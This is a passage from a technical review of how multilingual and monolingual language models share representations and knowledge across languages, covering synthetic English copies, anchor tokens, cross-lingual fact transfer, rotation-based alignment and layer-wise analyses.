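Other studies from this period had broadly similar results. Wu and colleagues' models transferred well without anchor tokens. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* also used copies. According to Schäfer and colleagues, it found more sharing when the two corpora had comparable content and when the languages shared special tokens such as the mask symbol.

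### Plenty of parallel sentences, poor transfer

A copy with the same word order is an easy case. Tang, Deshpande and Narasimhan (2022), in *ALIGN-MLM*, also made copies of English with reversed sentences, so that "the dog is asleep" becomes "asleep is dog the" in new symbols. They compared several ways of training masked models, one of which adds the translation language modeling of Lample and Conneau, which needs parallel sentences. When only the symbols differed, every method transferred almost perfectly. With reversed sentences, transfer was often poor, even with as many parallel sentences as monolingual ones:

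| Parallel sentences, relative to monolingual ones | Inference (accuracy) | Named entities (F1) | Parts of speech (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.8 | 40.2 | 66.9 |
| 10% | 65.8 | 59.4 | 63.6 |
| 25% | 67.2 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| 100% | 65.2 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| None, but a dictionary loss | 68.8 | 64.5 | 92.0 |
| Trained directly on the reversed language | about 75 | about 80 | about 95 |

Increasing the share of parallel sentences from 1% to 10% improved natural language inference and named entity recognition, but increasing it further made little difference. Part-of-speech tagging got steadily worse as the share grew. A tagger trained on English probably learns that the word after "the" is often a noun, which is misleading when the word order is reversed.

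The method in the fifth row uses no parallel sentences. It adds a term to the loss that pulls together the vectors of words that a dictionary lists as translations:

L = L_masked − (α/|B|) Σᵢ cos(E(xᵢ), E(yᵢ)),

where B is the dictionary, xᵢ and yᵢ are the two words of an entry, E gives their vectors and α sets the strength of the pull. With a dictionary covering a quarter of the vocabulary, it reached 92.0 on part-of-speech tagging. Across all the methods and copies, models whose word vectors matched better also transferred better, with a rank correlation of 0.73 for inference. Parallel sentences seem to have aligned the word vectors less reliably than a loss that targets them directly. Full reversal is harsher than the difference between most real languages, however.

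### Board-game moves as words

In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) replaced human language with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on 64 squares. A sequence of moves has an exact meaning, the resulting board position. Each invented language has its own tokens for the squares. An "atomic" language uses one token per move, a "split" language uses one to three, and a "compositional" language uses one token for the column and another for the row. The researchers wrote each of 20 million games in one randomly chosen language, so the corpus contained no translations, and trained a small next-token model on the games.

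The test for alignment used a probe, a small network that predicts the contents of each square from a hidden state. The probe was trained on games in one language and then used on games in the other. If the model's hidden states represent the board the same way in both languages, the probe should still work.

| Tokens in common | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two atomic languages | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
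| Atomic and split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

For comparison, a probe tested in its own language scores about 0.97, and one that reads the state before the first layer, which reflects only the latest move, scores 0.54. The languages were therefore not aligned without anchor tokens, but four anchors aligned them almost perfectly.

The anchors also worked indirectly. Two languages with no tokens in common reached 0.90 when each shared two tokens with a third language, and 0.97 when each shared four. With 20 languages and no anchors, the model formed clusters of aligned languages, but Hua and colleagues could not control which languages were grouped together.

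These scores slightly overstate alignment. Some probes for split and compositional languages reported every piece in the wrong colour, and Hua and colleagues counted this as success because it preserves the information. If a probe's answers need flipping, the states are alignable but not strictly aligned. In aligned models, editing the internal board with one language's probe changed the predicted moves in the other language nearly as accurately as using that language's own probe (an average error of 0.20 against 0.19, compared with 2.68 with no edit), so the later layers evidently use the shared board.

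This alignment did not produce transfer between the languages. Hua and colleagues trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, then fine-tuned them on varied games in one language. With eight anchors and well-aligned states, the models improved in that language but got worse in the other. Fine-tuning may have changed only the final steps that turn a board position into one language's tokens, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

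Transfer did appear when a model took input in both languages but always predicted the next move in a single third language. In the simplest case, fine-tuning in one language improved performance in the other just as much. An equivalent is harder to find for natural text, because a Finnish sentence has no obvious next word shared by all languages.

### Invented facts in two languages

Gaber and colleagues measured transfer of knowledge directly. They trained next-token models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters on text that was half English and half Arabic. Their Arabic corpus is a machine translation of their English one, but they used different documents for each language, so no document appeared in both languages anywhere in the training data.

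They then added the invented facts that CLeq relies on, for example that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. Each fact had five test questions and 200 to 300 short paraphrases per language, in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. Each of the 16 combinations of English and Arabic exposure covered 128 facts. The researchers spelled each name in both scripts, so the names shared no tokens either.

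For the smaller English–Arabic model, the fitted line for English questions is

accuracy = 0.489 + 0.000490 × N(English) + 0.00000312 × N(Arabic).

A thousand English appearances of a fact add 49 percentage points to accuracy, and a thousand Arabic ones add 0.3 points. The CLeq from Arabic to English is therefore 100 × 0.00000312 / 0.000490, or 0.64%. The average of the two directions is 0.9%. The line predicts 48.9% accuracy on facts the model has never seen. This is clearly too high, since models trained on one language scored about 34% on such facts, so the slopes are only a rough summary.

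| Training data | Parameters | CLeq |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| Two copies of English, identical documents | 360 million | −0.1% |
| English and Arabic, with code-switching | 360 million | 2.2% |
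| English and Arabic, with activation alignment | 360 million | 2.5% |

None of these models transferred much knowledge. The estimates are very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the smaller English–Arabic model runs from −5.5% to 7.4% and each row comes from a single training run. Gaber and colleagues warn against interpreting differences of a few points, so the rise to 5.9% in the larger model is weak evidence that scale helps.

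Both copies have the same grammar, writing conventions and subject matter, so these can't explain why the model kept the copies apart. This result also limits the explanation of Blum and colleagues, who argued that models separate languages when the language of a text is a clue to its content, because here it was almost no clue.

The row with identical documents is directly relevant to scattered translations. The corpus contained every document in both copies, yet a fact learned in one copy did not transfer to the other. Huang and colleagues got much of the benefit of adjacent translations from scattered ones in English and French, but they measured how well the model used a translation in its context, and those languages share many tokens.

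However, the copies could be aligned. In the smaller model, the average cosine between the word vectors of matching tokens was 0.012, and it rose to 0.560 after applying a linear map fitted on other tokens. Random matching gives 0 on this scale.

Both interventions in the table supply some parallel information. For code-switching, Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to replace random words with their translations in up to 60% of documents. The 2.2% is the best result from nine settings, whose results ranged from −1.2% to 2.2% without a trend. Activation alignment matches passages at similar relative positions in a document and its translation, and adds a loss that makes their states more similar. Its results across eight settings ranged from 0.3% to 2.5%.

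### Joining the two copies

Making the copies share tokens had a much larger effect. One method gives the vectors of a token and its copy the same values in a fraction p of their coordinates and leaves the rest independent. CLeq was 8.6% at p = 20% but rose to 82.7% at p = 50%. The score can therefore approach 100% when a model shares knowledge, which makes the values near zero more convincing.

Fully sharing a small set of tokens worked even better for its size. When both copies shared the 2% most frequent tokens, which make up about half of the text, CLeq reached 59.9%. Sharing only 0.1% of tokens, which make up 11.4% of the text, had no effect (−1.3%). How much text the shared tokens cover matters more than how many there are. Of two shared sets that each contained 8% of the vocabulary, the one covering 69.1% of the text gave 66.9% and the one covering 47% gave 51.7%.

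Sharing also requires tokens to have the same meanings in both copies. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies that used the same tokens with their meanings shuffled, so that the token for "dog" in one copy might stand for "boat" in the other. CLeq was −2.6%, the same as when the copies had no tokens in common.

Giving matching tokens in the two copies identical initial vectors helped, but CLeq reached only 78.6%, or 84.6% when both copies also had the same documents. Nothing in the loss keeps these vectors together, and they drifted apart during training, though their average cosine was still 0.94 at the end. On a second set of facts, about people with common names, the same initialization gave a CLeq of only 59.4%, but estimates from that set are noisier.

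Code-switching worked for the copied languages, with a CLeq of 71.8%, but failed for English and Arabic. If a program randomly swaps words for their copies, "asleep" and its copy can both follow "the dog is", so predicting either one pulls its vector towards the same hidden state. Each token has an exact counterpart in the copy, whereas an Arabic word may correspond to several English words or take several tokens, and its neighbours come in a different order. These differences could explain why code-switching failed for English and Arabic.

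### Writing Arabic in English words

These results suggested giving real languages common tokens. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a large dictionary, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic for "The small boy used a dictionary" becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". The dictionary covers 99.7% of the words in running Arabic text, and the rest are spelled reversibly in Latin letters. They number Arabic words that have the same English translation, as in "dog" and "dog1", so that the original text can be recovered.

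CLeq for English and Arabic rose from 0.9% to 12.6%, an increase of 11.7 points, with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 16.1 points reflecting uncertainty from the choice of facts. It rose from 1.9% to 23.3% for English and Russian, and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the 7-billion-parameter English–Arabic model. With a shuffled dictionary, which gives Arabic the same English tokens but the wrong meanings, CLeq for English and Arabic was only 3.0%.

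The absolute size of the benefit depends on the method of estimation. Gaber and colleagues also fitted a logarithmic curve, which matches the way models learn facts better than a straight line:

accuracy = a × log(N_A + λN_B + 1) + b,

where λ is the value of an appearance in the other language. For Arabic in English words, the curve gives λ = 0.49%, so a thousand Arabic appearances of a fact are worth about five English ones. The curve rises so steeply at the start that five can noticeably improve accuracy on a fact that never occurs in English, but for facts that also occur in English they matter little. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the three parameters of the curve can compensate for one another, which makes λ unreliable. The ranking of the main conditions is mostly the same under both methods, so it is safer to trust the ranking than the figure of 12.6%.

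Common tokens also did much less for Arabic than for the copies, as the table of CLeq scores shows:

| Coordinates in common | Two copies of English | English and Arabic in English words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 9.6% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 12.6% |

Replacing only the Arabic tokens that have a direct one-token equivalent gave just 1.6%. Differences in grammar, imperfect translations and the numbered words probably account for some of the remaining gap, but Gaber and colleagues leave the question open.

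The method needs no parallel corpus, but its training data isn't purely unaligned. A language model produced the dictionary by translating millions of Arabic words, so the training text contains word-level translation knowledge that ordinary Arabic text lacks.

### Translation pairs between copies

No condition in this work placed ordinary translation pairs side by side, so it cannot show whether such pairs would help a model share facts between languages. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) did place translation pairs side by side, but the translations were between copies of English, and they measured how well the models predicted ordinary text instead of testing facts.

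Models with about 1 million to 1 billion parameters were trained on up to eight copies of a language, using 131 billion tokens per run. Models trained on more copies learned more slowly and had a higher final loss. For example, a model with 14.7 million parameters reached a loss of 3.93 nats per token on one copy, and its loss was 0.15 higher with two copies and 0.31 higher with four. If the model had treated the copies as one language, its loss would not have increased.

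In the translation experiment, a share of the training text consisted of the same passage in two randomly chosen copies of the language, back to back. The models quickly learned to translate. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, the loss on the second half of each pair fell below 0.04 nats within about 60,000 of the million training steps. But for most numbers of copies, the loss on ordinary text barely changed. With two copies and 1 billion parameters, the penalty grew from 0.15 to 0.24 nats as the share of translation pairs increased.

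With eight copies, the pairs helped once they made up enough of the data. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the penalty stayed at 0.35 to 0.44 nats when pairs were a quarter of the data or less, and dropped to between 0.19 and 0.24 nats when they were half or more.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn to translate without merging its languages. As in the four-word example, an attention head can rotate what it copies while the two sets of states keep their separate orientations. The result is also evidence that a tiny number of pairs is not enough to fix the orientation, at least for copies with no other link. However, all the translation runs used a single random seed, and the sequences were only 64 tokens long.

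When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens in different copies identical initial vectors, the penalty disappeared. They also took a model trained on a single copy, duplicated its word vectors to make up to eight copies, and continued training. The model returned to its old learning curve after about 2% of the original number of steps. Good shared solutions therefore exist, but training from random vectors doesn't find them. Gaber and colleagues saw knowledge drift apart from a similar start, which suggests that the average loss can hide an incomplete merging of facts.

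A contrastive loss that pulled together the states of the same passage in different copies removed over 80% of the penalty for six or eight copies, but only 26% for four. For two copies, it didn't help when each passage was contrasted with 31 others. With 511 others, it reduced the penalty from 0.154 to 0.088 nats, so the lack of benefit was partly due to the small number of contrasting passages.

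### More copies and unequal amounts of text

The number of copies also seems to affect how much models share between them without any translations. At one point in the training of a 42-million-parameter model, Howe and Wingate observed that eight copies took five times as many steps as one copy to reach the same loss. Each copy had therefore received 5/8 as many tokens as the single-copy model needed. A model that shared nothing would need at least as many tokens per copy as a model trained on that copy alone, so some learning must have carried over between copies.

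Schäfer and colleagues found something similar using token efficiency, which is the number of tokens a monolingual model would need to match the multilingual model's performance in a language, divided by the number the multilingual model received in that language. With two copies of English in equal amounts, the efficiency was 0.89, so training on both was worse than training on each separately. With ten equal copies, it was about 1.7. They suggest that limited capacity forces the model to reuse its parameters, which fits the capacity argument.

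The balance between the copies also mattered. When 90% of the text was in one copy and 10% in the other, the efficiency for the rarer copy rose to 2.08. The model trained on 120 million tokens of that copy but performed as if it had trained on about 250 million. The average cosine between the vectors of matching words rose from 0.02 to 0.28, and the cosine between gradients from matching text rose from 0.07 to 0.53. One possible reason is that the model first learns mechanisms for the dominant copy, and connecting the rarer copy to them is then easier than learning a second set.

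The order of the text can create the same imbalance. In their longest runs, with 3.6 billion tokens, Schäfer and colleagues trained one model on an even mixture of the two copies throughout, and another on a 90/10 split that was reversed halfway through training. Both models received equal amounts of each copy overall. The second model had lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) in both copies, at 21.5 and 19.3 compared with 22.2 in each for the even mixture.

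The effect was weaker for English and French. At a 90/10 split, the efficiency for French was 1.05 without common tokens and 1.27 with them, and it fell below 1 with longer training. The hidden states of translations were no more similar than in the balanced model. The 80/20 split between English and Finnish in Leino and Tiedemann's corpora might therefore have encouraged some sharing in all four of their models, but the French result suggests any such effect was small.

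### Why earlier studies found more transfer

The early studies differ most obviously from those of 2026 in what they measured. A classifier that recognises contradictions in English can succeed in a copy of English if a few relevant features match. Answering a question about Arqous requires linking a rare name to a particular fact, which the model may have learned in only one set of tokens. General skills can evidently improve even when knowledge does not transfer. In Gaber and colleagues' English–Arabic runs, almost no facts transferred, but predictions in both languages were slightly better than after training on one language's half of the data alone.

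This can't be the whole explanation, because the balanced next-token models of Schäfer and colleagues also did poorly on classification, transferring little to one copy of English after fine-tuning in the other. Fake-English transferred almost perfectly in a masked model, so the training objective may matter. In the setup of Wu and colleagues, about 12% of all positions contain the same mask symbol in every language, and another 1.5% contain a random word, which can come from the wrong language. Both create links between languages that a next-token model lacks. But shared tokens covering 11.4% of the text did not improve knowledge transfer between two copies, so the mask symbol may not be sufficient. A direct test would train masked and next-token models on the same two copies and compare how well classification and invented facts transfer.

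Normalisation can also change how much transfer the same behaviour appears to show. Suppose that seeing a fact in Arabic raises a smaller model's Arabic accuracy by 20 points and a larger model's by 40, while seeing it in English raises their Arabic accuracy by 1 point and 2 points respectively. The larger model has a better Arabic score on facts that occur only in English, but CLeq is 5% for both models. Gaber and colleagues use this difference between raw scores and CLeq to explain why an earlier study by Li and colleagues found that gaps in knowledge between languages narrow as models grow.

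Shared scripts are probably the most important factor for natural languages. Gaber and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kallini and colleagues, which found that vocabulary overlap helps models generalise, especially when the shared tokens mean the same thing in both languages. Such tokens may also have aligned the European languages in Shao and colleagues' models without bilingual documents. English and Arabic share few such tokens, so the success of unaligned text with European languages is a poor guide to how well it works across scripts.

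## Models trained separately on one language each

Training one model only on English and another only on Finnish rules out every link between languages discussed so far. The models share no parameters or tokens, and no training sequence contains both languages. Any similarity between the models must come from the languages themselves, from what people write in them, or from how the developers built and trained the models.

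### Matching separate models by rotation

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word vectors trained on different languages form similar shapes, so a linear map fitted on a bilingual dictionary also translates words outside the dictionary. Later researchers needed only a list of numerals as a dictionary, or no dictionary at all. Wu and colleagues review this work and cite studies in which the shapes matched less well for distantly related languages.

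They then tried the same approach on whole models, using separate masked language models of English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. A rotation fitted on 10,000 translated sentences matched translations well. CKA between separate models was only slightly lower than between the languages of a bilingual model, and the difference shrank as the languages became more distant. To test transfer, they fed rotated Chinese states into layers trained to parse English or find names in English text. This mostly worked less well than using a bilingual model, and the gap was larger for finding names than for parsing.

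The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) predicts such similarity, because it holds that models converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their training data. The original evidence was that larger vision and language models agree more about which items are each other's nearest neighbours.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) questions how much of the rise in similarity with model size is real. CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, by an amount that grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of test items, and larger models usually have more dimensions. They also have more layers, so reporting the best-matching pair of layers gives them more chances of a high score by luck. After correction for both effects, CKA no longer clearly rose with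 model size, but agreement about nearest neighbours still did.

The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that it turned a trend of 0.68 for one model family into −0.85, because the maximum over layers expected by chance grows with the effective number of dimensions. At fixed layers, the corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates which items are related from how far apart they are, since models can agree on the relations but not the distances.

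### Nine small models and five larger ones

Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction on Goldfish, a family of small next-token models each trained on one language. They used the models for English, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Each main model has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 MB of text. For each of the 36 language pairs, the researchers gave both models translations of the same sentences and computed CKA between the models' hidden states. As a control, they shuffled one language's sentences so that the translations no longer matched.

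These are the last-layer averages for FLORES, one of four collections of test sentences:

| Unit of comparison | CKA, translations | CKA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, with later tokens weighted more | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Sentences, plain average of tokens | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Individual words matched to their translations | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The shuffled scores are well above zero for sentences, as Gröger and colleagues would expect. The gap between the columns is much larger than those scores and doesn't depend on picking the best layer, so it is good evidence that the models arrange meanings similarly. Words match less well than sentences, as they did in Shao and colleagues' bilingual models.

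However, the scores depend heavily on the test sentences. English and Chinese score 0.82 on FLORES but 0.43 on Tatoeba, another of the four collections. The Tatoeba score is still above the shuffled score of 0.17, so the languages do match there. A single CKA value is therefore a poor measure of how similar two languages are inside models.

CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 MB to 1,000 MB per language. The models trained on 5 and 10 MB have only 39 million parameters, so model size may explain some of the overall rise, but CKA also rose between models of the same size. CKA was also higher between languages with similar grammars, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between CKA and grammatical distance across the 36 pairs. In the full FLORES results, English and German score 0.85, and Chinese and Arabic 0.77. (The paper's main text gives a wider gap, 0.82 and 0.64.) CKA between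 English and each of Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic was also well above the shuffled level.

All the Goldfish models come from one research group and share a design, which could make them artificially similar. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different groups: Pythia for English, Zh-Pythia for Chinese, Tucano for Portuguese, Bielik for Polish and Minerva for Italian. The average CKA was 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

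### How monolingual the models are

Foreign text in a supposedly monolingual corpus could teach a model some of another language. Zhou and colleagues ran a language detector on 5,000 lines from each Goldfish corpus. In the eight non-English corpora of the main analysis, at most 0.1% of lines were English, or about 1 MB of a 1,000 MB corpus. This is less than the 5 MB used to train the smallest models, so it probably explains little of the similarity. The Swahili corpus, which is not one of the eight, had 1.5%.

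Like Shao and colleagues' filter, the detector misses translations that appear separately from their originals, so the two models' training data may include scattered translations. Some of the similarity may come from training on the same stories, although the models would still have had to learn similar representations of them independently.

The audit did not cover the five larger models. Minerva's developers describe it as an Italian–English model, with roughly half of its training text in English, so it does not belong in a strictly monolingual comparison. Leaving out its four pairs lowers the average CKA only from 0.71 to 0.70.

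### Computing the rotation

Finding the best rotation is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. With the English model's sentence states as the rows of X and the German model's states for the translations as the rows of Y, the aim is to find the rotation or reflection W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms are fixed, because a rotation doesn't change lengths, so the best W is the one that makes the last trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, here XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. The trace then equals tr(Σ VᵀWᵀU). Since VᵀWᵀU is itself a rotation or reflection, no entry on its diagonal can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when they all equal 1. This gives the solution

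W = UVᵀ.

In the four-word example, XᵀY has the rows (−17, 26) and (−22, 17), and the formula returns the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This matrix sends "dog" at (3, 1) to (−1, 3), the exact position of "koira". *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the method to make states in other languages resemble English ones, but first subtracts each language's average state. This removes any constant offset between the languages, such as the third number that marked the language in the earlier example.

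The formula works only if the rows match. If we pair each English word with the wrong Finnish word from the last column of that table, the formula still returns a rotation, but it is about 9 degrees clockwise instead of 90 degrees anticlockwise. "Dog" is then mapped closest to "vene", the Finnish word for boat.

Zhou and colleagues had about 5,000 translated sentences per language pair and used about 4,000 of them to fit W. Without a map, P@1 was 0.2%, close to chance, since the two models have unrelated orientations. They also tried two more flexible maps:

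| Map between the models | P@1 among test sentences | P@1 among test and fitting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Rotation or reflection | 88.7% | 77.5% |
| Any linear map plus an offset | 81.4% | 66.3% |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% |

The flexible maps came closer to the target vectors on average than the rotation did, but they found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because P@1 depends on angles, which a rotation preserves and a stretch distorts. The rotation did better still in the middle layers, reaching 97.7% for English to Chinese and 92.2% for English to Arabic, even with the larger set of candidates.

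The rotated states can differ considerably from the real ones even when P@1 is high. At layer 8, the total size of the remaining error was 79% to 93% of the size of the target states. The right sentence usually still ranks first because the error is spread over many directions in which the target states vary little. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as approximately matching along their dominant directions, with diffuse differences elsewhere. Those dominant directions alone can produce a high CKA.

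### Patching a state from one model into another

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model can use a rotated state by patching states between models that had learned different languages. They gave the English model "The capital of France is" and saved its state at "France" in every layer. They then gave the German model "Die Hauptstadt von Spanien ist" ("The capital of Spain is"). From a chosen layer through the last, they replaced its state at "Spanien" with the rotated state for "France". They used the rotation from the earlier sentence pairs without refitting it.

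They used 30 countries, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 combinations of an English fact and a different target fact. A combination counts as a success if

log p_patched(Paris) − log p_original(Paris) > 0,

where p is the German model's probability for the first token of the answer that belongs to the English prompt. The success rate is the share of combinations with a positive difference. If patching raises "Paris" from 0.1% to 0.2% while "Madrid" stays at 60%, that is a success, although the model still answers "Madrid". Zhou and colleagues describe the patch as flipping the prediction, which the measure does not establish.

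By this standard, the rotated English state succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases in French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. A state saved from the target model as it processed text about the other country in its own language succeeded in 76% to 98%. Random states with the same mean and covariance as the English ones scored about 50%, and unrotated English states scored clearly lower. The orientation of the states therefore matters, and the rotation corrects much of the mismatch between the models.

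The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the starting layer for each language from eight options after seeing the results. Taking the best of several layers inflates this score just as it inflates CKA. In German, the best layer gave 85%, while a fixed start at layer 2 gave 79.7%. They also used that fixed layer to test six other kinds of fact between English and German:

| Fact | Combinations | State from the German model | Rotated English state | Random state |
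|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

The rotated state beat the random one every time, but the chance level is not always 50%. For continents it is about 5%, so 53.3% is a substantial effect. The two states' 95% intervals overlap only for composers, where there are just 56 combinations.

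A stricter test would require "Paris" to gain more than "Madrid". Zhou and colleagues applied this test to the flexible linear map and excluded that map because it often raised the original answer more than the new one. They don't report this figure for the rotation, so it is unclear how often the patch raises the new answer more.

Even a perfect score would not show where the knowledge came from. The German model had probably already learned the capital of France from German text. The English state may only have identified the country, and the German model could then have recalled the capital itself. This would show that the two models represent France in compatible ways, but not that a fact learned only in English became available to the German model.

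### Why similar spaces can keep facts apart

The two models can be aligned by a rotation computed from about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair. At 130 characters a sentence, that is roughly half a megabyte per language, compared with 1,000 MB of monolingual training text. Training on unaligned text gave the two models similarly shaped representations, and the translations identified which points correspond. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, arguing that similar organisation does not by itself determine what a representation is about.

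This resolves an apparent conflict with the copied languages of Gaber and colleagues, whose word vectors could also be aligned even though facts did not carry over between the copies. Suppose the model learns from the first copy that Arqous is a spice, and stores this as a response to the state for "Arqous". The second copy's "Arqous" produces a state with a different orientation, which does not trigger the response. Zhou and colleagues rotate the state themselves, but nothing in ordinary pretraining does so.

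Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) support this account in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*. They generated sentences in two artificial languages from tree-shaped grammars. The abstract upper levels of the trees followed the same rules in both languages, but the lower levels, including the words, did not. Their small models placed translated sentences in similar neighbourhoods whether one model learned both languages or a separate model learned each.

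To test for alignment inside the joint model, they trained a linear classifier to read an abstract symbol from the model's states in one language, then applied it unchanged to the other. When no training sentence mixed the languages, the classifier did not transfer even with more data, although the geometry of the two languages did become more similar. It began to transfer when some sentences had parts replaced by their counterparts in the other language. The number of training sentences needed was inversely proportional to the share of parts replaced, so a tenth as much mixing required ten times as many sentences. These artificial languages share no tokens, unlike English and French, so the result is a better guide to distant languages with different scripts.

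Although a few thousand translations are enough here, adding the same translations to a training corpus might not merge two languages. The Procrustes formula finds the rotation that brings translations closest together, whereas pretraining rewards only better predictions. Howe and Wingate's models learned to translate between copies of a language while mostly keeping the copies separate.

It also does not prove that translations are necessary. Some methods match word vectors without a dictionary, using only the shapes of the two sets of vectors, and they may work for whole models too, at least in related languages. Zhou and colleagues did not test unsupervised methods. In preliminary work, they joined two Goldfish models into a bilingual system that came close to a jointly trained one.

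A more direct test of shared knowledge would add invented facts only to the English model's training text, rotate that model's states for the invented names into the German model, and ask the German model about them in German. If it answered correctly, the rotated states would have supplied facts it had never learned, rather than helping it retrieve facts it already knew.

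## How sharing develops in models trained on unaligned text

The representations in two separately trained models can have the same geometry but be rotated relative to each other. A single multilingual model processes all its languages through the same layers, so the representations of different languages can also coincide. Studies of such models often describe three stages, in which the early layers process the input in its own language, the middle layers represent meaning in a way that depends less on language, and the last layers produce words in the output language.

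### A shared middle

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for this picture in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). They studied Llama 2, whose two trillion training tokens were 89.7% English but included about 2.6 billion Chinese ones. They prompted the model for one-word translations, such as the French "fleur" into Chinese, and used the logit lens to find the most probable words at each layer. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word, "flower", rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer.

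Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers use an abstract concept space that is closer to English words than to Chinese ones, so the model isn't necessarily translating everything into English first.

How English the middle layers look also depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares the logit lens with a probe that ignores the output vocabulary. The probe describes the typical hidden states of each language at each layer, then estimates which language a new state most resembles. On the same states, the logit lens gave more weight to English, while the probe gave more weight to the language of the prompt and showed languages mixing in earlier layers. The two methods seldom identified the same language at any point in the training of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the only model families in the comparison with public checkpoints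 (copies saved during training). In OLMo 2, which was trained on an English corpus, the probe assigned states to one language with high confidence in nearly every layer, so not every model clearly mixes languages in its middle layers.

Patching gives firmer evidence than either method. Dumas and colleagues found that they could change the concept in a translation prompt without changing the output language, which suggests that the model represents the two separately. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) extends the finding from word meanings to grammar. Patching every component of a large model takes too many runs, so this study uses attribution patching, which estimates each component's effect from gradients.

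The models in such studies differ in their training data. The developers of EuroLLM, a model for European languages, deliberately included parallel data. Researchers also often use BLOOM because its developers released checkpoints. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a corpus of 498 datasets in 46 natural languages, so it probably contains some translations.

### Copying comes before translation

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained their own model to follow how sharing develops from near the start of training. They trained the 24-layer, 1.7-billion-parameter model on 37 billion tokens of filtered web text. Half the text was English, and the rest was split equally among Chinese, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. They added no parallel data and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens.

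They tested each checkpoint on translating single words. Each prompt gives five worked examples and then a new word, such as "dance", to translate into German. With 100 words for each of the 72 ordered language pairs, the test has 7,200 items. In 4.4% of them, the correct answer is identical to the original word, like "ala", which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. In another 18.5%, the two words share some tokens. In the remaining 77.1% they share none, so a model cannot solve those items by copying tokens.

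| Tokens processed | State of the model |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | Copies a word from the worked examples in 33.6% of its answers, the highest rate in the run |
| 7.5 billion | Starts to copy the word it should translate more often than words from the examples |
| 9.5 billion | Repeats a word correctly 94.1% of the time when the task is to repeat it |
| 11 billion | First translates words that have no tokens in common with the answer |
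| 18.8 billion | Has middle layers that work almost as well as the final ones |
| 37 billion | Translates 32.1% of the words correctly |

Between 7 and 15 billion training tokens, up to 56.3% of the model's answers were copies of the original word. Other answers only started like it, such as the French "irréparable" for the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken). By 9.5 billion tokens, the model chose the grammatical sentence in a pair over 90% of the time in each of the six European languages, so it had learned a good deal of grammar before it could translate.

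The model that Shao and colleagues trained without bilingual documents still copied often at the end of training. Copying may be common early in training and decline more slowly when the corpus contains few translations.

Copying also seems to depend on particular parameters. Körner and colleagues identified some in the attention units of the first three layers. Halving them in the final model cut the number of exact copies from 2,203 to 964 and lowered translation accuracy by less than four points.

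### Dating the middle layers by swapping

Accuracy alone cannot show when a shared representation formed, because a model may have one before it can turn it into the right words. Layer swapping separates the two by combining layers from different points in training. Körner and colleagues divided their model into a bottom block (layers 0 to 9), a middle block (10 to 15) and a top block (16 to 23). To examine the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, they did the following:

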